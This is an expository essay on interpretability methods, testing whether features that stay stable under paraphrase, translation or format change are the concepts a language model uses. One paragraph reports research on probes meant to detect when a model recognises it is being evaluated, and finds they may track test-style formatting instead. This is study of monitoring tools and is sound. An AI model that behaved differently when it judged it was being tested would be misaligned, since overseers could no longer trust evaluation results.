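# Invariance under meaning-preserving rewrites as a test for the concepts a language model uses

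## Concepts, features and the case for the invariance criterion

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Much interpretability work on these models searches for the internal states that represent concepts, such as a particular bridge, the plural, or the relation between a word and its opposite. There are many candidate states, so researchers need a way to identify the right one. A popular test is to change the input's wording, language or layout while preserving its meaning, and then look for what stays the same inside the model. Whether the model actually uses the state that passes this test is a separate and disputed question.

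In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four language models prompts about seven relations, such as opposites, cause and effect, and singular and plural, in several formats. For opposites, the open-ended English prompt lists five words with their opposites and then a sixth word with the answer left blank. The French prompt does the same in French. The multiple-choice prompt is an English quiz with four lettered options per word. It gives three solved examples and ends at an open bracket, where the model has to supply a letter. The right continuation for "hot" is therefore "cold" in English, "froid" in French, and a letter such as "b" in the quiz.

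These three answers have no token in common, and the French prompt shares almost no words with the English one. Anything the three cases share must therefore lie in the model's computation between prompt and answer. It could be a state that means "give the opposite". Or the model might have learned a separate routine for opposites from each of three kinds of text, with nothing shared between them. That would be odd in a person, who learns once what an opposite is, but training a network to predict text does not rule it out.

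### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Interpretability researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, then

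$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head at the end of the prompt, where the answer is due, can read information from the word "hot" or from the solved examples and write it into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

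A single number in the stream rarely means much by itself. Most researchers instead start from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can also represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles to each other. A feature is a direction, subspace or learned unit that researchers take to stand for something.

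This is a working assumption, and there is some evidence against it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward any of four unrelated tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also built two vectors that each worked for one task and whose sum worked for a third task unrelated to either. Hewitt grants that some directions may still behave linearly. But if his results are at all typical, two phrasings could produce activations that point in the same direction but affect the model differently because their magnitudes differ, and a test that compares only directions would miss this.

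Researchers can get candidate directions from labeled examples, or they can let a second network find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network of the second sort, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE approximates an activation $x$ by

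$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\Big]$$

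where the first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

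The dictionary does not capture the rest of the variance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further defects. SAE features suffer from splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrower features, and from absorption, where a narrow feature replaces a general one in cases the general one should cover. Either could make a model look more tied to a format than it is. For example, if a feature were split into English and French halves, each half would fail a test that the whole feature would pass. They also found that the model's own neurons, taken before the feed-forward network's final projection, gave circuits about as small as SAE features did, so the choice of unit is still open.

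### Four tools and the questions they answer

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations, for instance whether a prompt asks for an opposite or a synonym. Its accuracy measures decodability, or whether the information is present in the activations. Since the training happens outside the model, a probe can accurately read information that no later layer uses.

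Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Opiełka and colleagues describe a clean prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and a corrupted one that pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". In both, the model must then supply the word that goes with "clean". If a head's activation from clean runs raises the probability of "dirty" in the corrupted run, the head carries something that the output depends on. Patching tests whether activations are interchangeable, meaning that each can replace the other without changing the relevant output.

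Concept erasure edits activations so that a probe, usually a linear one, can no longer read the property. Ablation is a blunter method that sets chosen units to zero or to their average over a dataset. Both methods test whether the removed information is needed, either by a classifier or by the model itself. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that ablating only the multilingual features reduced the performance of classifiers of grammatical properties to near chance. This is direct evidence about the classifiers but only indirect evidence about the model's own output.

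Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$ with $\alpha$ setting the strength, or holds an SAE feature at a chosen value. If the output changes as intended, the answer to "can it control?" is yes. But the intervention may push activations far outside the range that ordinary text produces. When Templeton and colleagues held one feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can change the output, but not how much it does so at normal strength.

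### Where the criterion comes from

The idea of finding a concept by what stays constant is older than language models, and its best-known evidence comes from human brains. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that matters for memory, to find the source of their seizures. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name, but not for other images of Catwoman. A photograph and a printed name share almost no visual features. The team concluded that the responses were compatible with an abstract representation of the person's identity. Interpretability researchers now make the same inference about features.

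They called a unit (a single neuron, or a few that the electrode could not tell apart) invariant if it responded mainly, though not necessarily only, to different pictures of one person or thing. To qualify, a unit had to separate those pictures from the rest better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those were invariant. Only 8 responded selectively to both a person and that person's name, so the Halle Berry cell was an extreme case even among the units that responded to a picture.

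Later recordings found more such cells but also showed that their invariance is partial. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, reserve the term "concept cell" for units that respond to exactly one picture and to the matching written name; 86 of their 314 selective units did. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed every stimulus thirty times to compare the responses properly, where earlier studies had often used six. Of the 47 cases they found of a cell responding to an identity, 77% held up across different pictures, 38% included a response to the written name, 45% included one to the spoken name, and 28% had all three. When a cell responded to both a picture and the written name, the timing of the two responses differed significantly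 in 44% of pairs, compared with 8% for two pictures. A cell can therefore count as invariant because it fires to both kinds of stimulus, while its response still differs between them. Whether two responses are close enough to count as the same depends on the measure used, for models as well as for cells.

The 2014 review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* states that representing the meaning of a stimulus involves a high degree of invariance to its sensory details. These recordings could not show what the cells are for. The patients of Quian Quiroga and colleagues only had to press a key to report whether a picture contained a human face, which does not depend on whose face it is. The same paper points out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. So the cells are probably not responsible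 for recognition, and the usual proposal is that they serve memory. Niediek and colleagues found correlational evidence for this. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the feedback picture appeared, while patients were recalling its subject from a story they had learned.

In language models, the idea took hold with early SAE work. Templeton and colleagues reported in May 2024 that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet were multilingual and also responded to images, although they had trained the SAEs on text alone. The Golden Gate Bridge feature became the standard example. They fed the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any parenthetical English removed, and this feature had the highest average activation in every language. Another feature fired on a misspelled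 variable in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. This is rather good practice, because it tests whether a feature's response changes with the meaning as well as whether it stays constant when the meaning does.

Templeton and colleagues did not treat such firing as proof that the model uses a feature. They wrote that the code feature's responses to bugs did not show that it had a corresponding effect on behavior, so they used steering to look for one. When they forced the feature up, the model produced an error message for correct code, and when they forced it down, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without its bug. They also said they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. The features' labels were also open to doubt. *Scaling Monosemanticity*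 reports that the bridge feature activates more weakly on other monuments and tourist sights. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that naming it after its strongest examples gives false security. Templeton and colleagues answer in part that the largest activations have the most influence on behavior.

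Later work examined whole computations. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), which studied models trained on different mixtures of languages, also found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers. For the "hot" and "cold" example, at least in its English and French versions, these results make a shared state much more likely than three unrelated routines. Evidence about translation may not extend to a multiple-choice quiz, which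 is a different sort of rewrite.

### The argument in steps

The inference from "this feature stays the same" to "this is the concept the model uses" rests on roughly the following argument.

1. A concept's representation should not change when only the wording of the input does.
2. Features that track the surface of the input, such as its language or layout, do change.
3. So what survives a meaning-preserving rewrite is the concept.
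4. The model answers alike across rewrites, so its answer must run through what survives.
5. So the surviving feature is the concept the model uses.

The conclusion is the invariance criterion. Steps 1 to 3 are about what a feature represents, and recording activations can provide evidence for them, as recording cells did for the neuroscientists. Step 4 adds a claim about what the model does. People are most likely to grant this step without noticing, because it seems wasteful for a network to build an abstract state for "opposite" and then answer by some other means. Opiełka and colleagues discuss a closely related claim, the single-circuit hypothesis, that format-invariant representations are mainly what enable a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They dispute it by distinguishing "function vectors", which drive the answers, from "concept vectors", which are more invariant.

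Step 1 fails if the model stores a concept together with its format, so that "opposite, in French" and "opposite, in a quiz" are different states with different functions.

Step 3 fails if the rewrites leave a nuisance unchanged, meaning a property other than the target concept, such as the general topic. A feature that tracks the nuisance will then be as invariant under the rewrites as one that tracks the concept.

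Step 4 fails if the model computes matching answers in different ways, because the invariant feature may then carry information about the concept even though altering it does not change the answer.

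## What a meaning-preserving rewrite keeps fixed

A concept's representation should not change when only the wording of the input does. This is hard to test because rewrites often shift the meaning slightly, and often keep much besides the meaning, such as names. If the meaning shifts, a feature that represents the concept may change too, and researchers will wrongly discard it. A feature that tracks a name instead of the concept will pass the test if the rewrite keeps that name.

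### Paraphrase

In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) point out that linguists use the word "paraphrase" much more broadly than its strict definition, which requires two sentences to mean exactly the same thing. They work with "quasi-paraphrases", which convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 operations that produce them. Turning an active sentence into a passive one barely changes the meaning. But their list also allows "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to become "Google bought YouTube", and a school bus that "seats" 40 students to become one that "crams in" 40.

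They applied each operation to about ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, 85% of changes between active and passive, 70% of changes like the YouTube one, and only 30% of those that swap a device for its user ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off"). The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The percentages are rough because the samples were so small. Still, a researcher who asks a language model for twenty paraphrases of a prompt will probably get a mixture of these operations, some much more likely to preserve meaning than others.

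A paraphrase varies vocabulary, grammar and tone. It normally keeps the language and topic, as well as numbers and proper names, which can rarely be written another way. For *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has an original, twenty paraphrases, ten "soft" changes of meaning that stay on topic and ten "hard" ones that leave it. For example, the original "What is the official language of France?" is grouped with a paraphrase about which language holds official status in France, a soft change about France's currency and a hard change about the longest river in South America. If the rest of the group follows this pattern, a feature that tracks the word "France" is stable under all twenty paraphrases and changes only under the ten hard changes. Only the soft changes distinguish it from a feature for official languages,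 which would change under them too.

### Translation and change of format

Translation replaces nearly all the words at once, so it looks like a much stronger test, but it usually keeps names and numerals, the order in which the text gives its facts, and the number of examples in a prompt. Related languages also share parts of words. Frege, the German logician, gave "Olives are delicious" and "Oliven sind köstlich" as sentences that express the same thought, but their first words have five letters in common, which a model may process as a shared token. Removing parenthetical English, as Templeton and colleagues did, guards against only the most obvious overlap. Translation can also add meaning. A translator who puts "you" into French has to choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", which adds information about the speakers that is not in the English.

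A change of format, such as turning a question into a multiple-choice item, can keep most of the words but alter the layout. Of the three kinds of rewrite, it is the most likely to also change the task. The open-ended prompt for the opposite of "hot" requires the model to produce a word, while the quiz version includes the right word and requires the model to find it and give its letter. A feature that differs between the two might represent "opposite" in only one format, or it might be involved in the extra step of matching an answer to a letter.

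Many requests also have no multiple-choice version. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests in the layouts of standard AI tests to see whether probes that seem to detect testing actually detect the layout. She used a language model to sort the requests into general knowledge, school science, arithmetic and "other", then rewrote only those that fitted a test template. This was sensible, but it limits any result about format to requests that could have been test questions.

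### How fine is "the same meaning"?

Even a careful rewriter has to decide how much difference counts as a change in meaning. Frege's *On Sense and Reference* (1892) gives the classic example of this difficulty. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways, and Frege calls the way an expression presents its object its sense. Someone who does not know that they are the same planet has two concepts of it, and can accept that the morning star is lit by the sun while doubting that the evening star is.

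Suppose a researcher includes swapping "morning star" for "evening star" among the rewrites, since the swap cannot make a true sentence of this kind false. If a model has one internal state for "morning star" and another for "evening star", both states fail the test, while a feature that responds to Venus under either name passes. The researcher then reports one concept where the model has two. The distinction may well matter for the output, because a model that answers questions about them has to track that the morning star appears before sunrise and the evening star after sunset.

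Substitutions that depend on world knowledge are common in real paraphrase data. Bhagat and Hovy's example is "The government declared victory in Iraq" and "Bush declared victory in Iraq". In their small sample from a Microsoft paraphrase corpus, such changes made up 32% of those they labeled, and the annotators accepted 95% of these substitutions.

A finer standard would require a rewrite to express the same thought as the original. *Frege's Epistemic Criterion of Thought Individuation* (Hawkins, 2022) reconstructs the most promising of Frege's three criteria for this. On that criterion, two sentences express the same thought if anyone who grasps both and judges whether one is true must immediately judge the same of the other. In Hawkins's own version, it must be trivial that one is true exactly when the other is. This standard separates "the morning star" from "the evening star", and "2²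 = 4" from "2 + 2 = 4". A test of logical equivalence would treat the two equations as the same, so it could not distinguish a feature for squaring from one for adding. However, Speaks argues in *Individuating Fregean sense* that it is surprisingly difficult to find a reading of Frege's criterion that implies anything substantial about sameness or difference of content.

Even a perfect standard for whether two sentences express the same thought would not suit every feature. Frege held that "this dog howled" and "this cur howled" express the same thought and differ only in what he called coloring. Replacing "dog" with "cur" should leave a feature that represents the animal unchanged, but it should change a feature that represents contempt. The same applies to "seat" and "cram in". Whether a rewrite preserves meaning therefore depends on the concept under study, so one set of paraphrases cannot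 serve for all concepts.

The opposite mistake is to treat two expressions as equivalent when the difference between them matters to the target. For example, rewriting "not good" as "bad" makes the opinion more negative, because something can be not good without being bad. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, encountered this problem while testing whether probes for negative sentiment in product reviews were actually responding to words like "not" and "never". Even for probes trained on data where negation and sentiment were unrelated, removing a negation raised the negative-sentiment score by about 6% to 7% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. Klein thinks the stronger wording may explain this. If so, the probes were responding correctly to a small change in meaning, and a simple invariance test would have counted that as a failure.

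### How researchers make and check rewrites

Language models now write most rewrites, and Klein's procedure is one of the more careful. For the product reviews, Klein instructed a model to add or remove a nuisance, such as negation, while keeping every fact and the strength of the opinion. The model proposed replacements for particular phrases, and a program applied them by exact match, so the rest of the review could not change. The program then checked that the nuisance had changed according to a word list, that no more than 35% of the words were different, and that the length was stable.

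Two further checks dealt with meaning. Klein gave two language models the original and the edited text in random order, without telling them which was which or which property was supposed to differ. The models judged whether the sentiment and its strength were the same in both texts, and reported any loss of fluency or other change of meaning. Klein kept only the edits that both models accepted, between 41% and 93% depending on the dataset. Withholding this information makes sense because a model told what should stay the same may be more likely to report that it did.

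Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and so change neither the target nor the nuisance. Any edit disturbs a model's activations somewhat, and the placebo edits show roughly how much. In the median case, they moved the probes' scores by 1% to 6% of the gap between the two classes. The comparison is not quite fair for one dataset of restaurant reviews, because people wrote the other edits there and changed more of the text than the placebos did.

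Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. When the planted error reversed the opinion in a product review, both judges still accepted 6% to 8% of cases. When it made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker, one judge accepted 58% to 68% of cases, but the second was stricter, and both accepted 18% or less. Both judges accepted 52% to 88% of minor changes of fact, depending on the dataset, though Klein's rule deliberately allows small changes of meaning and some of the planted ones were trivial. Two other language models, which agreed with each other only moderately, later read a sample of accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as wrong. Typically, the negated phrase was weaker than the original, such as "not ordinary" for "one-of-a-kind". An edit that passes both judges may therefore still have altered a detail or the strength of an opinion.

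Some swaps fail simply because they change what the text claims. Klein replaced the names of religious and sexual minorities in online comments with those of majority groups, and the judges rejected most of the results. A comment reporting that a baker discriminated against a gay couple makes a different claim if the couple is straight.

Format changes need their own checks. Devbunova's test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary requests 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length. She therefore sampled requests of matching length. To separate layout from tone, she made three versions of each suitable request, one with a test layout, one with a formal academic tone, and one with both. The rewriting model also sometimes filled in the answer to the question it was reformatting, and this flaw, unnoticed at first, hid much of the effect. With these answers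 removed, the share of rewritten multiple-choice requests that a probe classified as tests rose from between 55% and 70% to about 95%.

### The rewrites define the concept

Suppose every rewrite does what its maker intended. It is still possible to say, without looking inside any model, what a test based on them can find. Let $R$ be the set of rewrites and let $q$ be any property of a text, such as its topic or the relation it asks about. The properties that the whole set preserves are

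$$K(R) = \{\, q : q(r(x)) = q(x) \ \text{for every rewrite } r \in R \text{ and every text } x \,\}$$

A feature that tracks any member of $K(R)$ will be stable under the rewrites, whether or not the researcher had that property in mind. Adding a new kind of rewrite can remove members from $K(R)$ but cannot add any. A feature that is stable under paraphrase, translation and a change of format is therefore better evidence for a concept than one that is stable under paraphrase alone.

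The theory of how networks learn from altered images has the same structure. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the hidden causes of an image into content, which the alterations always leave unchanged, and style, which they may change. It proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained to give altered versions of an image similar representations recovers the content, up to an invertible transformation. Language models are not trained this way, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the definition of content still does. Content depends on which alterations are used, so if they never change color, color counts as content. The theorem also shows only that the content is recovered as a block, not that the one property the researcher is interested in can be separated from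 the rest.

This can go wrong in a search for a feature that represents care for animals. Suppose a researcher starts with a text from *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025): "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food." The researcher translates it into French, German and Spanish, collects some unrelated sentences for contrast, and finds a feature that is active on all the translations and on none of the unrelated sentences. The feature could represent care or the name Alejandro, which every translation kept.

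| Text | A feature for care | A feature for "Alejandro" |
|---|---|---|
| Alejandro feeds the injured bird | active | active |
| The same in French, German and Spanish | active | active |
| A sentence about tax law | inactive | inactive |
| Jelani feeds the injured bird | active | inactive |
| Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it | inactive | active |

The researcher's experiment consists of the first three rows, in which the two features behave identically. Testing more languages would not distinguish the features as long as the name stays the same. Only the last two rows distinguish them, because the first of these changes only the name and the second changes only the deed.

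Names are a particular concern. Manchanda and Shivaswamy gave versions of these stories to 14 text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that similar texts get similar vectors. In 13 of them, the story in which Alejandro feeds the bird was closer to the one in which he eats it than to the one in which Jelani feeds it. The stories with Alejandro also share other words, such as "injured", so the names may not fully explain this result. In a larger experiment, they changed only the names of people and countries in film plots, making twenty versions of each. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across models, where 1 would mean that the names made no difference. They treat any shortfall as bias, which seems too strong, since moving a story from Belgium to France changes it slightly, but the effect is large for a change that leaves the plot alone.

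Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, found something similar for nouns in general. In the models they studied, the similarity of two sentences depended more on sharing participants than on sharing a predicate, and it hardly mattered who did what to whom. A translation keeps all the participants, so such a model could score well on it even if it captured little of the event. *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (2020) reports that a model meant to identify the relation between two named things often did better when given only the names than when given the sentence with the names masked. These results are about whole-text vectors and classifiers, and a single feature inside a generative model may behave differently. Still, they make it risky to test only with rewrites that keep the names the same.

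Swapping the names accounts only for the effect of names. Researchers can build rewrites only for nuisances they have thought of. Klein's tests cover one or two nuisances per dataset, so the probes' sensitivity to all others is unknown.

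## How invariance is defined and measured

On the simplest definition, a feature is invariant if it does not change under rewriting. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature's value on a text $x$, and $R$ for a set of meaning-preserving rewrites. The definition then requires

$$\phi(r(x)) = \phi(x) \quad \text{for every rewrite } r \in R \text{ and every text } x$$

A feature with the value 5 on every text is perfectly invariant but carries no information about the texts. People who train image networks face the same problem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that if the only goal of training is to give altered versions of an image similar representations, a network can reach it by mapping every image to the same point.

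The definition therefore needs a second half: the feature must change when the meaning does. Dasgupta and colleagues state both halves for a whole activation vector $\Phi(x)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are paraphrases and $x_3$ means something else, then

$$\Phi(x_1) \approx \Phi(x_2), \qquad \Phi(x_1) \not\approx \Phi(x_3)$$

"Approximately equal" has no natural cutoff, so in practice researchers measure one difference relative to the other. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, made an early comparison of this kind for single units in image networks. The global firing rate $G$ is the share of all inputs on which a unit's activation exceeds a threshold. For the local firing rate $L$, they took inputs that activated the unit almost as strongly as possible, transformed them step by step, and counted how often it still fired. A unit that fires on 1% of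 all inputs but on 80% of the transformed ones has a ratio $L/G$ of 80, while a unit that always fires has a ratio of 1.

### Invariance and equivariance

Some features change under a rewrite, but in a regular way. A representation is equivariant if each rewrite $r$ has a fixed effect $M_r$ on it:

$$\Phi(r(x)) = M_r(\Phi(x)) \quad \text{for every text } x$$

Invariance is the special case in which $M_r$ changes nothing. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), which uses this definition for images, stresses that the same mapping must work for every input. Without that condition, the definition would rule out almost nothing, because some mapping always fits a single text.

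The stricter version in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) covers only changes that form a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a polygon. Every change in a group has an exact inverse, but paraphrasing has none because many originals could have led to the same paraphrase. Equivariance is therefore a looser idea for text.

Whether a model's activations count as invariant can depend on how they are compared. Suppose that translating any prompt into French adds the same vector $v$ to the activation. The activation is then not invariant, but its component perpendicular to $v$ is, and so is the difference between the activations for a prompt about opposites and a prompt about plurals. A researcher who compares raw activations will find a language effect, while one who first subtracts each language's average activation will find none. Which result better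 describes the model depends on whether its later layers use the component along $v$.

### Measures for whole activations

Cosine similarity is the most common measure of whether two activations are alike:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Hewitt's results suggest that the lengths can matter too. A more basic problem is that one large shared component can make the cosine high. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because of their shared first number, although their other numbers differ. If every text has that large first component, a cosine of 0.99 between two paraphrases is no evidence of shared meaning. Subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. The cosine between paraphrases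 therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosine between texts of different meaning.

Representational similarity analysis includes this comparison. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brain regions. The basic step, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, is to compute how different the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli and put the results in a square matrix. Two such matrices are easy to correlate, even if one comes from a brain and the other from a computer model, because nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit, as *Representational geometry* explains. *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks* describes a version in which one of the matrices represents a hypothesis and the two are compared with a rank correlation.

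To test for a concept, the hypothesis matrix has a 1 for each pair of prompts about the same concept and a 0 for every other pair. Take four prompts, about opposites and plurals, in English and French. There are six pairs, and the similarities here are invented:

| Pair of prompts | Similarity of activations | Same concept | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites in English and in French | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
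| Plurals in English and in French | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposites and plurals, both in English | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposites and plurals, both in French | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposites in English, plurals in French | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposites in French, plurals in English | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The similarities correlate at 0.87 with the same-concept column and at exactly 0 with the same-language column, even though language does affect these activations. Among the pairs about different concepts, a shared language raises the similarity from 0.4 to 0.6. The correlation is still 0 because every same-language pair is also a different-concept pair, which lowers its similarity, and here the two effects cancel. Fitting both columns at once would recover the effect of language. The same problem can affect any ranking by such scores, including the one Opiełka and colleagues use to select attention heads.

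Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two full sets of activations. Let $X$ hold the activations for $n$ English prompts, one per row, and $Y$ those for their French translations, each with its column averages subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives an intuitive reading. CKA is the cosine between two matrices, one with the similarities among the English prompts and one with those among the French prompts, and it runs from 0 to 1. A constant representation gets no score at all, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros.

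Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to compare networks trained from different random starting points. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so they wanted a measure that does not change when the activation space is rotated or its overall scale changes. They did not want invariance to every invertible linear map, because they proved that a measure with this property gives the same result for any two representations whose activations for the $n$ inputs are linearly independent. This is a risk with language models, which often have about 4,000 dimensions, when a researcher has only a few hundred prompts.

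Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing two networks but is risky when comparing activations within one. Suppose the French activations are an exact rotation of the English ones. CKA is then 1, but the direction that stands for sentiment in English may stand for topic in French, and a later layer with fixed weights would process topic as if it were sentiment. So a CKA of 1 is compatible with equivariance and does not imply that the activations are interchangeable. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Roughly, a direction with a tenth of the spread counts a ten-thousandth as much, because variance is the square of spread and CKA squares the variance. Kornblith and colleagues have good reason to use this weighting, since the directions with the most variance are similar across separately trained networks. But a direction with little variance can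 still have a large effect on the output.

### Whether an SAE feature still fires

Since an SAE feature can be fully off, researchers can simply count how often it stays on. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1} \; \Pr_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big]$$

where $A_i(x) = 1$ means that the feature is active on $x$, and $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ is a distribution over paraphrases of $x$. In words, it is the probability that a feature active on a text is also active on a paraphrase.

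The measure takes its name from Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), who ran a slightly different test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activated the feature, without describing it, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity was the share of new texts that also activated the feature. For a watermelon feature, the new texts might be about a watermelon-eating contest or a state vegetable. Because the new texts are not paraphrases of the originals, the test measures whether a feature covers its whole concept.

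Most features had high sensitivity, but some did not. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the sampled features scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were poor matches for a feature's activating snippets, Tian and colleagues had people compare the two without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption by narrower features is one known cause. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened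 snippets, which removed 79% of the sample in the widest SAEs.

Huang and colleagues studied why features switch off under paraphrase in TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ highest feature scores and set the rest to zero. A feature can switch off because a few others overtake it, even if its own score barely changes. In one case with $k = 128$, a feature ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cutoff. A paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved it to rank 155, which switched it off. The feature counts as failing the invariance test, even though the paraphrase may have changed the model's activation very little.

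In SAEs trained on the small model GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity tended to be slightly higher in SAEs with more active features. The two teams used different models and mostly different types of SAE, and they counted different features, so the general effect of $k$ is unsettled.

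Both versions of sensitivity test only the first half of the definition, so a feature that is always on scores a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues classed a feature as common if it was active on at least half of all activations, and in their smallest SAE these features had an average sensitivity of 0.998. Some of that score is due to chance, because a feature that switched on at random half the time would score 0.5. Dividing by the overall firing rate would correct for this, and Goodfellow and colleagues' two rates make that possible.

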